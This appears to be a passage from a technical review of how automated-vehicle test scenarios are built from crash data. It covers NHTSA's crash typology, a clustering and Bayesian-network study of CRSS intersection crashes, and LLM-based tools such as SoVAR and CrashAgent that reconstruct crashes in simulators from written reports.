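The most frequent type in the typology, in which a vehicle hits a stopped lead vehicle, includes crashes that call for very different tests. Najm and colleagues acknowledge that in about half of them the lead vehicle slowed to a stop and the follower then hit it, so the type overlaps with "lead vehicle decelerating". In the others, the lead vehicle may have been standing in a queue for a minute. The follower was already slowing down in 12% of cases and just starting to move in 8%.

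The same system can pass one "lead vehicle stopped" situation and fail another. An ego vehicle that travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. If it detects a stationary car 60 metres ahead and takes one second to react, it stops with 29 metres to spare. If the other car is instead 15 metres ahead, moving at the same speed, and brakes to a halt at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle with the same reaction time hits it at about 5 m/s after it has stopped. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the ego vehicle would stop a metre short.

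In a third version, Rao and colleagues' suddenly revealed vehicle scenario, the car ahead changes lanes and exposes a stationary one. They reviewed a similar real crash from 2018 in Culver City, California, in which a car with driver-assistance systems engaged hit a parked fire truck. The order of events makes this scenario hard, but the name of the crash type leaves it out. Coded crash sequences can restore some of that order, as the next section explains for intersections.

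### Human frequencies and AV frequencies

A scenario's share of crashes depends on how often the situation arises and how often drivers fail in it. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes in each of two situations. The first arises a million times and they fail once in 10,000. The second arises 1,000 times and they fail once in ten. An AV that never gets distracted might fail only once in 100,000 in the first situation but still once in ten in the second. It would have 10 crashes of the first kind and 100 of the second, so a test library with equal numbers of each would mislead its developers. Crash records contain only the product of the two factors. To separate them, a builder needs data on how often each situation arises, which come from recordings of ordinary driving.

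The first large set of AV crashes suggests that they differ from crashes between human drivers. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, classified 1,437 such crashes of light vehicles up to June 2025. Rear-end crashes made up 31%, close to the 29% in the 2004 typology, but the AV was in front in 97% of them. In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one is always the striker, so a scenario library based on the typology would naturally put the system under test in the following car. That is an important test, but it covers almost none of the AVs' actual rear-end crashes.

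Backing is another mismatch. Other vehicles reversing into the AV made up about 13% of the crashes that Wiacek classified, whereas "backing up into another vehicle" was 2.2% of crashes in 2004. Part of the gap must come from the data, because AVs drive mainly on city streets and their operators report minor bumps that human drivers would probably settle without the police. The figures also come from crash counts without mileage, so they can't show whether AVs are safer.

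The last entry in General Motors' list of 44 crashes was a "new" crash, one that might not have happened without a new safety technology. Najm and colleagues moved it to "other" because they had no practical way to count such crashes in the national databases.

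## Intersection crashes in CRSS sorted into 55 scenario types

NHTSA's typology gives each crash a single label, which leaves out most of the order of events. A crash sequence restores some of it by listing the crash's coded events, from the vehicles' movements beforehand to the last impact. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2022), in *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation*, turned such sequences into test scenarios for two-vehicle intersection crashes, which make up more than a quarter of US crashes. They had already tried sequence analysis on AV crashes in California in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021).

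Each scenario combines a type of crash sequence, which describes what the vehicles did, with a description of the surroundings. The types come from grouping similar sequences, and the descriptions of the surroundings come from a statistical model of which crash codes tend to occur together. The operational design domain (ODD) here includes driver behaviour such as speeding, which is a wider use of the term than usual.

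### Which crashes they kept

The CRSS files for 2016 to 2018 contain about 150,000 crashes. Song and colleagues kept those that involved exactly two vehicles, neither of them parked, and that happened at or were related to an intersection. Both vehicles had to be cars, SUVs or light trucks without a trailer. They dropped crashes in work zones and those involving buses, emergency vehicles or alcohol. This left 39,850 records, which represent 5,887,588 crashes, an average of about 148 per record.

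The alcohol filter is less reliable than the others because it uses the version of the alcohol code in which NHTSA imputed missing values. If as many values were missing in 2016 to 2018 as in 2024, the filter kept or removed more than a third of crashes based on imputed values.

The researchers wanted "common" crashes, and thought that special ones, such as those involving drunk drivers, trucks or motorcycles, might unfold differently and need their own analysis. That is reasonable for a first demonstration, but an AV will also meet such road users at intersections, and a tester would have to find those scenarios elsewhere.

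### Fixed roles for the two vehicles

CRSS calls the vehicles in a crash Vehicle 1 and Vehicle 2, but the manual doesn't explain how it orders them. The turning car may be Vehicle 1 in one record and Vehicle 2 in the next, so the records aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues renumbered the vehicles by crash type code. When a car turns left across the path of an oncoming one, for example, the turning car is always Vehicle 1. Where the codes don't distinguish the roles, the vehicles keep their original numbers.

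A tester can then use each scenario twice, first with the driving system as Vehicle 1 and then as Vehicle 2.

### From codes to sequences

Each sequence combines the three pre-crash variables for both vehicles with the crash's entries in the event file. CRSS has 160 possible codes for these four elements. The researchers merged similar codes into 71: 14 movements, 29 critical events, 11 avoidance manoeuvres and 17 events during the crash. For instance, all collisions with fixed objects became a single code.

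The left-turn crash from the earlier sections, in which the oncoming car brakes and then hits the turning car, becomes 2ST-2OEO-2B-1L-1L-1NA-2XV. The digit that starts each term is the vehicle's number.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2ST | The oncoming car is going straight |
| 2OEO | Another vehicle enters its lane from the opposite direction |
| 2B | Its driver brakes |
| 1L | The turning car is turning left |
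| 1L | Its own left turn is what makes the situation critical |
| 1NA | Its driver takes no avoiding action |
| 2XV | The oncoming car hits the other vehicle |

The oncoming driver's braking is listed before the turn that caused it because the pre-crash codes of the vehicle credited with the first event in the crash always come first. Each vehicle's own codes are in chronological order, but the order of the two blocks shows only which vehicle hit the other.

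The sequences have between 7 and 16 events. In the three longest, cars left the road after the collision and hit one thing after another. Of the 39,850 sequences, 36,924 (93%) have exactly seven events, consisting of six pre-crash codes and one collision. Song's 2021 dissertation, *Traffic Crash Patterns and Causations based on Sequence of Events*, which gives a fuller account of the same study, describes this as a limitation of the CRSS event file. For most of these crashes, the sequence adds only which car hit the other to the pre-crash variables. The method is new in comparing all six pre-crash codes at once, whereas NHTSA's rules use one or two at a time.

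### Measuring how different two crashes are

Grouping similar sequences requires a measure of how different any two are. Song and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, which is the lowest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. In their example, every operation has a weight of 1 and ABCD is turned into ACB. Inserting a C after the A and then deleting the final C and D takes three operations. Deleting B to get ACD and then replacing D with B takes only two. No single operation is enough, so the distance is 2.

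An algorithm finds the minimum without trying every possibility. Let L(i, j) be the distance between the first i elements of one sequence and the first j elements of the other. Then L(i, 0) = i, L(0, j) = j, and

L(i, j) = min{ L(i−1, j) + 1, L(i, j−1) + 1, L(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the two elements match and 1 if they don't. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. Filling in the grid row by row gives the answer in the bottom right corner:

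| | Start | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The pseudocode in the 2022 study takes a maximum where this formula takes a minimum, and it adds a substitution cost even when the elements match. A maximum works only if the costs are negative. The researchers calculated their distances with TraMineR, an established software package, so the error probably affects only readers who implement the method from the printed pseudocode.

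Researchers can weight the edits differently. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2023), in *Impact of Event Encoding and Dissimilarity Measures on Traffic Crash Characterization*, counted a substitution as 2, which would put ABCD and ACB 3 apart. That study compared Levenshtein with four more elaborate measures on 2,676 single-vehicle crashes on interstate highways. It scored each measure by how closely the resulting groups matched CRSS's own crash types, on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. With merged event codes, Levenshtein scored 0.355, close to the best measure's 0.359. Agreement with the CRSS types is a slightly odd yardstick, though, because groups that matched them perfectly would add nothing to them.

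### Clustering within each crash configuration

Song and colleagues grouped the sequences by weighted k-medoid clustering. The algorithm chooses k sequences from the data as centres, or medoids, and assigns every other sequence to the nearest one. It looks for the centres that minimise

Σ wᵢ d(xᵢ, mᵢ),

where xᵢ is a sequence, mᵢ its nearest medoid, d the distance between them and wᵢ the sampling weight. A record that represents 250 crashes therefore pulls on the centres more than one that represents nine. Each centre is also a sequence that really occurred, which an average of several sequences would not be.

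They ran the clustering separately within each of the ten crash configurations already defined in CRSS. For each configuration, they tried different numbers of groups between 2 and 25 and plotted four measures of clustering quality. One of these, the silhouette width, compares a sequence's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For rear-end crashes, the four measures together looked best at 12 groups. Repeating the procedure for the other configurations brought the total to 55 groups.

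| Configuration | Records | Share of crashes (weighted) | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear end | 14,784 | 39.1% | 12 |
| Turn across path | 7,932 | 18.6% | 3 |
| Turn into path | 6,777 | 17.2% | 9 |
| Straight crossing paths | 7,160 | 15.9% | 14 |
| Sideswipe or angle, same direction | 1,692 | 5.1% | 9 |
| Backing, U-turns and others | 1,218 | 3.5% | 2 |
| Sideswipe or angle, opposite directions | 117 | 0.3% | 2 |
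| Head-on | 153 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Forward impact, same direction | 8 | 0.02% | 1 |
| Forward impact, opposite directions | 9 | 0.01% | 1 |

This keeps rare crashes separate. Type e3 consists of eight forward-impact crashes that would almost certainly have ended up in a large rear-end group if all 39,850 sequences had been clustered together. In its leading example, a car brakes and steers right because another vehicle has entered its lane, hits the back of the car ahead, leaves the road and hits a fixed object. That would be a demanding test for an AV, but the sequence accounts for only 17% of the type's weight, and with only eight records in the type, it may well represent a single crash.

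### Types that describe the same situation

Some of the 55 types differ from each other only in how the coder filled in the form. In four of the rear-end types, the leading sequence is a car going straight that hits a stopped one:

| Type | Striking driver's avoiding action | Stopped driver's avoiding action | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| d12 | Unknown | None | 17.1% |
| d7 | Braked | None | 3.5% |
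| d11 | None | None | 2.9% |
| d9 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.2% |

Together these four scenario types make up about a quarter of the crashes. Types d9 and d12 differ in whether a stationary car is recorded as taking no avoiding action. If the AV replaces the striking car, all four become the same test, because the human driver's reaction no longer matters.

Other pairs differ only in what happened at or after the impact. In l13, the most common type of straight crossing-path crash, Vehicle 1 hits Vehicle 2 as they cross. The leading sequence of l7 is the same up to the collision, but Vehicle 2 then leaves the road and hits a fixed object. An engineer testing whether an AV avoids the crash needs only one of them.

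Merging the codes also removed some important distinctions. The code OEO covers both an oncoming car that crosses the lane line and a car that comes out of a side street or driveway and turns to go the opposite way. As a result, type j3, a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, has the same leading sequence as type k3, a left turn out of a side street. Only the older CRSS configuration code distinguishes the two types, and the sequence adds only which vehicle hit the other.

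The library does improve on NHTSA's typology in one way, by grouping crashes that involve a left turn across oncoming traffic. NHTSA's typology spreads these crashes over several scenarios, but the library puts nearly all of them into two types, j2 and j3, which together make up 17% of the sample. The traffic signal becomes a separate variable that a tester can look up.

### The Bayesian network

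The second part of the scenario, the surroundings, comes from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each variable is a node, and arrows, called arcs, run from some variables (the parents) to others. It stands for a formula for the probability of any combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | Sᵢ),

where Sᵢ are the parents of variable xᵢ. The model needs only a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents, which is far less than one for every combination of everything. The network of Song and colleagues has 16 variables, including the sequence type, the worst injury, the manner of collision, five driver factors such as speeding, and eight conditions such as the weather, the type of intersection and the traffic control.

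A hill-climbing algorithm chose the arcs. At each step it tried adding, removing or reversing one arc, and kept the change that most improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. It stopped when no change helped. In the software's version, the AIC equals ln L − k, where L is the likelihood of the data and k is the number of probabilities to estimate. The 2022 study gives the penalty as 2k, which doesn't match its description of the score. The researchers then removed one arc by hand, from lighting to weather, to simplify the network.

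The dissertation lists the 20 arcs in the final network and how much the score would fall without each one. The strongest arc runs from sequence type to manner of collision, as expected, since a rear-end type nearly always means a front-to-rear collision. The links between weather and road surface and between time of day and lighting are also among the top four. The most useful strong arc for a scenario builder runs from sequence type to traffic control.

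The network has no arc between sequence type and weather. Weather depends only on the time of day, so the network assigns nearly the same share of rain to every type of crash. The arc may be missing only because of the penalty for added probabilities. With the study's seven weather categories, an arc from the 55 types would add about 650 probabilities, and a real but modest link between rain and some types of crash might not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. Testers therefore can't use the network to find which crashes become more common in rain.

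The arcs also don't show causes. The network has an arc from sequence type to traffic control, although the traffic control was in place long before the crash. The researchers interpret the arc to mean that if one knows the sequence type, one can infer which kind of control was probably present. This interpretation is sound because P(A)P(B|A) equals P(B)P(A|B), and data of this kind often fit an arc equally well in either direction.

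They also tried a network with arcs from human factors and conditions to the sequence type, and found those arcs weak. Song concludes in the dissertation that the data did not support the idea that sequence types depend on these factors. That conclusion goes too far. The study has at least 17 combinations of traffic control and six of speeding, so making the sequence type depend on just these two would take 17 × 6 × 54, or about 5,500, probabilities. The AIC penalty for that many would be large even if both factors mattered a lot.

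### Querying type k3

Type k3 shows how the network would help a scenario builder. In this crash type, which makes up 3.9% of the sample, a car going straight on the main road hits a car turning left out of a side street. In the leading sequence, the through car comes from the turning driver's left.

Song and colleagues queried the network for the conditions of k3 crashes. The software answers by generating random crashes from the network and keeping those that meet the condition. According to the documentation of bnlearn's *cpquery* function, results can therefore differ slightly between runs, so the researchers averaged 1,000 of them. An average run gave about 857 draws of k3:

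- 25% were at four-legged intersections with a sign on the turning car's approach only;
- 22% were at three-legged intersections with the same control;
- 15% were at four-legged intersections with signals on both approaches.

The remaining 38% fall into many smaller combinations, including one draw in eight where the intersection type is unknown. The 2022 study labels the column for these draws "Other" and the one before it "Roundabout". The dissertation labels the same columns "Unknown" and "Other", which fits the data better, since the intersection type is unknown for 21.8% of the whole sample.

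From this the builder can write a functional scenario set at a four-legged intersection in daylight, with a stop or yield sign for the turning car and none for the through car. About 82% of the draws were in the daytime, and in 95% neither driver was speeding. The researchers also note that the share of crashes with speeding is 2% both by day and by night. Speeding in this network depends only on the sequence type, so within a type the two shares must be equal apart from simulation noise, and their match is not a finding about drivers.

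The network is most useful for combinations with few records. Suppose the builder wants k3 at the most common kind of intersection, at night and in the rain. About 25% of draws have the right intersection, 18% are at night, and it rained in 9% of all crashes, which multiply to about 0.4%. At the average weight, k3 has roughly 1,500 records, so a direct count would find about six crashes, far too few for a stable estimate. The network instead uses shares from much larger groups. This assumes that the factors are nearly independent, which can't be checked with only six crashes.

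### Fatal crashes and an impossible result

The researchers also queried which types are most frequent among fatal crashes, and the result was j2, j3, k3, l7, l12 and l13. Deaths occurred in 0.4% of the 39,850 records, or about 160 crashes, an average of three per type. Because injury severity has no parent except the sequence type, this query amounts to counting the fatal records of each type. Repeating the simulation a thousand times removes its noise but adds no fatal crashes, so the order could change if a few reports were different.

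A third query gave the mix of types at intersections with signals, and the result for four-legged ones can't be right. Type i1, in which a car going straight drifts over the lane line and hits a stopped oncoming car, is the most frequent by far, with 2,176 of about 8,820 draws, or 25%. But the whole configuration that includes i1 has only 117 records in the sample, about 0.3%. Even if all of them had happened at four-legged intersections with signals, i1 would make up far less than a quarter of the crashes there. The related type i2 is also far too common.

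The dissertation gives the same numbers, also without explanation. Something presumably went wrong between the clustering and the network, perhaps in how the types were labelled. Song and colleagues list i1 among the most frequent types at signals and suggest sampling crashes from this distribution to build simulations. A quarter of the tests would then simulate a crash that hardly ever happens. Without i1, the plain rear-end type d12 would rank first with 18%, followed by the left turns j2 and j3 with 14% and 12%, but the unexplained error makes these figures doubtful too.

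### Did the weights reach the network?

The 2022 study mentions sampling weights only for the clustering, and its data summary suggests that the network did not use them. In that summary, 7.6% of crashes involve a death or a suspected serious injury. Crashes that kill or seriously injure someone in a passenger vehicle are about 1.7% of all police-reported crashes but 11% of the records that CRSS aims to collect, so the 7.6% appears to be an unweighted share of the records.

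If the network was learned from the same raw records, it will overstate how often each type leads to serious harm. It would distort the mix of crash configurations less. Turns across the path of another vehicle make up 19.9% of the raw records and 18.6% of the weighted crashes, and rear-end crashes make up 37.1% and 39.1%, respectively. But head-on crashes would appear about 1.6 times as often as they should.

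Omitting the weights may change the network's arcs as well as its probabilities. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) compares networks learned from an opinion survey without weights to networks learned after resampling the respondents in proportion to their weights. On average, only 23% of the arcs in either version appeared in both. Some of that difference must be resampling noise, and opinion data are unlike crash codes, but the same check would be easy to run on the CRSS network.

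### Making k3 run in a simulator

Even with a correct network, k3 is still a functional scenario, and a tester has to add the numbers. Suppose the through car drives at 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the most common speed limit in the sample, and the turning car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and has to cover 6 metres to reach the through car's path. The turning car arrives after √(2 × 6 / 2) = 2.45 seconds, in which time the through car covers 49 metres. The two therefore reach the same point together if the through car is about 49 metres away when the turn begins.

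Small changes in the assumptions move this distance a lot:

| Turning car | Through car | Time to reach the path | Gap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| From rest, 2 m/s² | 45 mph | 2.45 s | 49 m |
| From rest, 3 m/s² | 45 mph | 2.0 s | 40 m |
| From rest, 1.5 m/s² | 45 mph | 2.8 s | 57 m |
| From rest, 2 m/s² | 35 mph | 2.45 s | 38 m |
| Rolling at 5 m/s, then 2 m/s² | 45 mph | 1.0 s | 20 m |

CRSS doesn't give the gap or the acceleration, and its code "turning left" doesn't show whether the driver stopped first. These details determine how useful the test is. An AV in the role of the through car that reacts within a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 49 metres to stop. In the first row of the table, it stops just short of the crossing point. In the last row, it reaches that point before its brakes act, so no system with that reaction time could avoid the collision by braking.

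The gap also determines the crash type. Suppose the turning car has to travel 14 metres before its tail is out of the way, and neither driver reacts. With a gap between 49 and 75 metres, the through car hits the turning car, which is a k3. With a gap between about 45 and 49 metres, the turning car hits the side of the through car, which is a k4. For left turns across oncoming traffic, j2 and j3 are likewise one situation with slightly different timing, and a simulator would produce both from the same range of gaps.

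### Validation and the case for combining sources

Song and colleagues did not run any of their scenarios. They propose testing an AV in them and counting a scenario as useful if the AV fails to stay safe. That standard would also accept scenarios every system would fail, such as the rolling turn at 20 metres. In the dissertation, Song suggests a better check, in which human drivers would face the scenarios in a driving simulator and their crash rate should come close to a rate fixed in advance. This would at least show whether the parameters are realistic.

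The researchers argue that the library complements sources with motion data, namely naturalistic driving recordings and reconstructed crashes. This seems right, and the method can't be expected to do more. The library can show that left turns out of side streets deserve testing, that most crashes involving them happen in daylight, and which signs or signals the intersection should have. Recordings and reconstructions can supply the gaps and accelerations. The researchers describe combining the library with motion data to produce concrete scenarios as an important next step.

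Their claim to have improved on earlier groupings of crashes, such as the clusters behind Warwick's Safety Pool library, is harder to accept in full. They base it partly on the sequences capturing how the vehicles interact, but the sequences have only seven codes in 93% of cases and no times, so they capture little of that interaction.

### Later work on the missing step

Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem, but they used different data and did not test the 55 types. Waymo's research page *Determination of functional scenarios* describes a method for grouping two-vehicle intersection crashes from 2017 to 2020 in CISS, the database of investigated crashes. The method generates artificial crashes with random features and trains a decision tree to tell them from the real ones. The branches where real crashes concentrate become the scenarios. Each scenario is a short list of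 conditions, such as the road layout or the type of signal, which is easier to read than a distance from a central sequence.

*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) comes closer to the combination that Song, Chitturi and Noyce had in mind. It converts national crash data and naturalistic driving data to the same parameters, merges them, and samples concrete tests from the parameter ranges. The crash data provide a rate per mile, so that one scenario, for example, accounts for 38,856 of 293,572 vehicles in fatal crashes, or 0.15 per 100 million miles.

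Using video avoids the need to merge sources but provides fewer crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from 143 video-recorded crashes between two passenger cars from 2017 to 2023. It selects rear-end crashes, the most common type, and builds a logical scenario from the most frequent value of each condition: clear weather, daylight, a dry and straight six-lane road, and no signal. Choosing each condition separately can produce a combination that rarely occurs. A Bayesian network can avoid this problem if it includes the relevant arcs.

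For intersections, the motion still often comes from a model. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses an intersection as one of its two test settings. Despite the paper's title, all of its intersection crashes were simulated. The researchers ran a traffic prediction program until vehicles collided, then sorted the crashes into front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes.

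## Turning written crash reports into simulator scenes

The 55 scenario types are built from crash codes that do not record how the vehicles moved. Test scenarios can also be built from the written account of a crash and, where one exists, the sketch of the scene. An account can give the order of events and some idea of their cause, for example that a driver drifted off the road, steered back too sharply and crossed into the path of an oncoming van. The public CRSS files do not include these accounts, so researchers mostly use NHTSA's in-depth investigations: NMVCCS, CISS and the Crash Injury Research Engineering Network (CIREN), which collects detailed cases on how crashes injure people.

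In 2019, Alessio Gambi, Tri Huynh and Gordon Fraser published AC3R (Automatic Crash Constructor from Crash Reports), an early program for recreating crashes in a simulator from written reports. It analysed the grammar of each sentence, matched the words to a structured vocabulary of crash terms, and wrote a script that simulated the collision. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), AC3R could handle only simple crashes, such as a rear-end collision between two vehicles, and would probably struggle with free-form descriptions. *TARGET* (2023) adds that AC3R needed well-formatted reports and that methods of its type tend to spot keywords without understanding the text.

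Later programs used a large language model to read the reports. *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 150 NMVCCS reports. AC3R correctly identified the drivers' actions in 44% of cases and the type of collision in 12%. The corresponding figures for SoVAR, which uses GPT-4, were 76% and 91%.

### From report to running scene

The newer programs follow much the same steps. First, a language model reads the report and fills in a form. SoVAR's form has ten fields, including the weather, the number of lanes, the speed limit, and each vehicle's lane, direction and actions. The model's instructions cover awkward cases, such as a turn that a driver intended but never began, which doesn't count as an action.

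The program then needs a road. SoVAR searches an existing simulator map of San Francisco for roads of the right type with enough lanes, so a crash at a small rural junction may end up on a wide city street. Other programs build a road from the description. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) downloads the real road from OpenStreetMap, which is possible because it uses fatal-crash records from FARS that include coordinates.

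Next come the paths. SoVAR writes the crash as a set of constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them at once. Each car must follow its lane or turn as the report describes, and both must end in the area where their paths cross. They must also arrive together:

Σ tᵢ (striking car) = Σ tⱼ (struck car),

where each t is the time the car spends on one stretch of its path. In the published example, a car keeps one speed throughout an action, and that speed may not exceed the limit. A driver who was speeding therefore becomes a law-abiding one.

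Finally, the program runs the scene and checks whether the reported crash happens. TRACE, for instance, checks whether the language model's starting positions are on the road and face the right way. If they aren't, it sends the error back to the model for another attempt. To turn the scene into a test, the tester lets the driving system control one of the cars. In SoVAR, the other cars follow their computed paths whatever the system does.

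### One report, step by step

Here is a short report, made up for this example:

> Vehicle 1 was eastbound in the left-turn lane at a four-way intersection with a traffic signal. Vehicle 2 was westbound in the inside lane. It was dark and the road was dry. The speed limit was 40 mph. Vehicle 1 turned left on a green light and the front of Vehicle 2 struck its right side. The driver of Vehicle 1 thought she had time.

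A language model should have no trouble with this, but much of the scene still has to come from elsewhere.

| Part of the scene | From the report | Supplied by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Four-way intersection, signal, left-turn lane | Number and width of the other lanes, size of the intersection |
| Light and weather | Dark, dry | Exact hour, clouds, street lighting |
| Turning car | Eastbound, turned left on green | Speed, whether it stopped first, how sharply it turned |
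| Oncoming car | Westbound, inside lane | Speed, starting distance, whether the driver braked |
| Collision | Front of one car into the right side of the other | Exact point of impact, timing |

The driver's remark that she thought she had time is the best clue to the cause of the crash, but none of SoVAR's ten fields can record it.

Suppose the turning car travels 9 metres between leaving its lane and the point of impact. If it moves at speed v₁ and the oncoming car at v₂, they collide when the oncoming car is 9 × v₂ / v₁ metres from the point of impact at the start of the turn. Any pair of speeds under the limit works. The tester puts the driving system in the oncoming car, with the same reaction time (one second) and braking (7 m/s²) as in the side-street example.

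| Turning car | Oncoming car | Distance when the turn begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m | Hits at 5.5 m/s |
| 6 m/s | 17.9 m/s (40 mph) | 27 m | Hits at 14 m/s |
| 3 m/s | 10 m/s | 30 m | Stops 13 m short |
| 3 m/s | 17.9 m/s (40 mph) | 54 m | Stops 13 m short |

All four scenes are consistent with the report. The system passes two easily and fails the other two, one at a speed that might dent a door and the other at about 31 mph. The result here depends on the turning car's speed, which the report doesn't give.

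The programs choose such numbers differently. SoVAR uses whichever solution its solver finds, and Guo and colleagues note that results can vary between runs. Txt2Sce, which works from California's reports on AV collisions, gives a car 6 m/s by default and a bicycle 3 m/s. The pipeline in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) uses 10 m/s when the report gives no speed, and can vary it between 8 and 12 m/s. Even 12 m/s is only about 27 mph, well below the 40 mph limit in the example.

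### What CrashAgent does and how well

*CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) searches for the missing numbers instead of using a default. It also uses the investigators' sketches, which show lanes and positions that the text often leaves out. It draws on 32,640 CISS reports with diagrams and summaries, and divides the work among three "agents", each a set of prompts and tools around a model that can read both text and images.

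The Sketch Agent reads the diagram. Because models are bad at counting lanes in a busy drawing, the agent cuts the drawing into pieces, such as one strip of road or one vehicle position, asks about each piece, and combines the answers. When the answers conflict, it follows a fixed order of priority. For example, it takes the number of lanes from the pieces that show lanes, even if the pieces that show vehicles suggest a different number.

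The Road Agent classifies the crash site as a single road, an intersection or an interchange. It fills in lane counts, curves and angles, and fixed tools turn these into a map file. The Scenario Agent then assembles the crash from a set of 42 ready-made elements, such as a starting position, a speed change or a lane change, and leaves the numbers blank.

A genetic algorithm fills in the missing values. It tries many sets of values, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to get new ones. A set scores well if the vehicles that collided in the report come close enough together, the others stay apart, and multiple impacts happen in the reported order. Constraints rule out some unrealistic solutions, such as an implausibly short following distance before a rear-end crash.

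Li and colleagues tested the agents on 150 randomly chosen reports, 100 for the road and 50 for the crash. They compared the agents with a plain model that wrote the files directly.

| Measure | Plain model | CrashAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lane counts | 41% | 50% |
| Average error in the number of roads | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Scenes that contain a collision | 8% | 92% |
| Correct number of road users | 90% | 98% |
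| Correct relative starting positions | under 20% | over 60% |

The rise in the collision rate from 8% to 92% mostly shows that the search works. The algorithm's first goal is to bring the vehicles together, so a high collision rate is expected whether or not the scene resembles the crash. The starting positions are a better test of that resemblance. If 60% of them were right, at least 32% of the scenes would show a collision between vehicles that had started in the wrong arrangement (92% + 40% − 100%). Half of the roads also have the wrong number of lanes, and a missing turn lane can change who has room to swerve.

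Li and colleagues also tested the Sketch Agent on 100 artificial road layouts with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7. They report that it improved accuracy with all three, but their table shows this only for single roads. On intersections with clean drawings, Claude's share of correct lane counts fell from 48% to 37% with the agent. Today's models may well read sketches better.

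CrashAgent also uses a model to assign fault for the crash. In both published examples, the fault goes to the car whose front hit the other's side, on the grounds that the struck car had entered the intersection first. In the left-turn report above, the same reasoning would put the oncoming driver at fault, even though that driver had the right of way. Li and colleagues test the fault assignment by changing the blamed driver's behaviour until the crash no longer happens, but they acknowledge that changing the other driver's behaviour can also prevent the crash.

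### Failures in Apollo and Autoware

Li and colleagues didn't run a driving system in their scenes. The other three programs were used on open-source driving software.

| Program | Reports | How accuracy was judged | Driving system | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoVAR | NMVCCS: 150 to test reading, 150 to test reconstruction, 200 to test driving | Researchers' own reading of the reports; collision angle in the simulator | Apollo 6.0 | 25 collisions |
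| CrashAgent | 150 from CISS | Lane counts, collisions, road users, starting positions | None | Not applicable |
| Txt2Sce | 387 California AV reports, reduced to 33 starting scenes | Three researchers compared answers and scenes with the reports | Autoware | 1,788 unexpected behaviours, 179 of them collisions |
| Extended Scenic | 100 from CIREN | 50 hand-written versions; two people rated 20 scenes | Autoware | 1 to 3 rule violations in each of six scenes |

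Guo and colleagues compared SoVAR with a method that kept the tested car's route and gave the other vehicles random paths. The random method produced only 4 collisions, so the reports helped find difficult situations. Apollo failed to slow for a fast car crossing an intersection, turned without giving way, and did not brake for cars pulling out of parking spaces. The tests covered only part of the software, because the simulator could not reproduce laser-scanner data in bad weather and Guo and colleagues instead gave Apollo the true positions of all objects. Darkness and rain in a report therefore did not affect the object data Apollo received.

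In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) moved further from the original crashes by changing speeds, weather, vehicle types and obstacles in the 33 starting scenes. This produced 4,373 new scenes, of which they ran 1,832 after removing near-duplicates. Nearly two-thirds of the unexpected behaviours were jerky or abrupt motion. In another 185 cases, Autoware failed to set off.

Some of these failures came from real bugs. In one, a mismatch between two planning modules left the car stuck in a loop. In another, parts of the software started in the wrong order. Bugs like these are worth fixing whether or not the scene ever happened, which seems the strongest argument for generating scenes from text. But the bugs have little to do with the reported crashes, so counting them doesn't give a crash rate.

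The finding that 73.7% of the collisions happened in rain or fog should also be interpreted carefully, because Txt2Sce generates the weather itself. If the runs were split evenly between sun, rain and fog, two-thirds of them would be in rain or fog.

The Extended Scenic results are harder to interpret. Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 variants per scenario and report that these consistently triggered the intended violations, such as crossing into the oncoming lane. In one case the crash report described a brake failure and the scene forced the car into the intersection, so the violation is no evidence about the driving software's judgement. For the other scenarios, the published counts do not separate violations caused by Autoware's decisions from those the scenario forced.

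### Faithful to the report or to the crash?

The accuracy figures in these studies mostly measure how closely the model's output matches the report. Safa and colleagues had a person fill in the correct form for each of 50 cases, working from the same documents as the model. The model's answers matched the person's perfectly for the road and the environment, and 97% of the time for the vehicles. The form also allows "not mentioned" for items such as weather and time of day, so the model's answer is counted as correct if it gives "not mentioned" when the report omits the weather. The next stage of the program then fills in a default value for the missing item.

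SoVAR's reconstruction rate has a similar limit. It was 93% at intersections, 73% at T-junctions and 82% on straight roads, but a scene counts as a success if the cars cross no lines illegally and collide at the reported angle. Guo and colleagues describe the paths as derived from correctly parsed actions, which suggests that errors in reading the reports don't count against the rate. In Txt2Sce, the researchers corrected the model's mistakes by hand before making the scenes, and 31 of the 33 then matched their reports. The other two had the wrong timing, the detail least covered in the reports.

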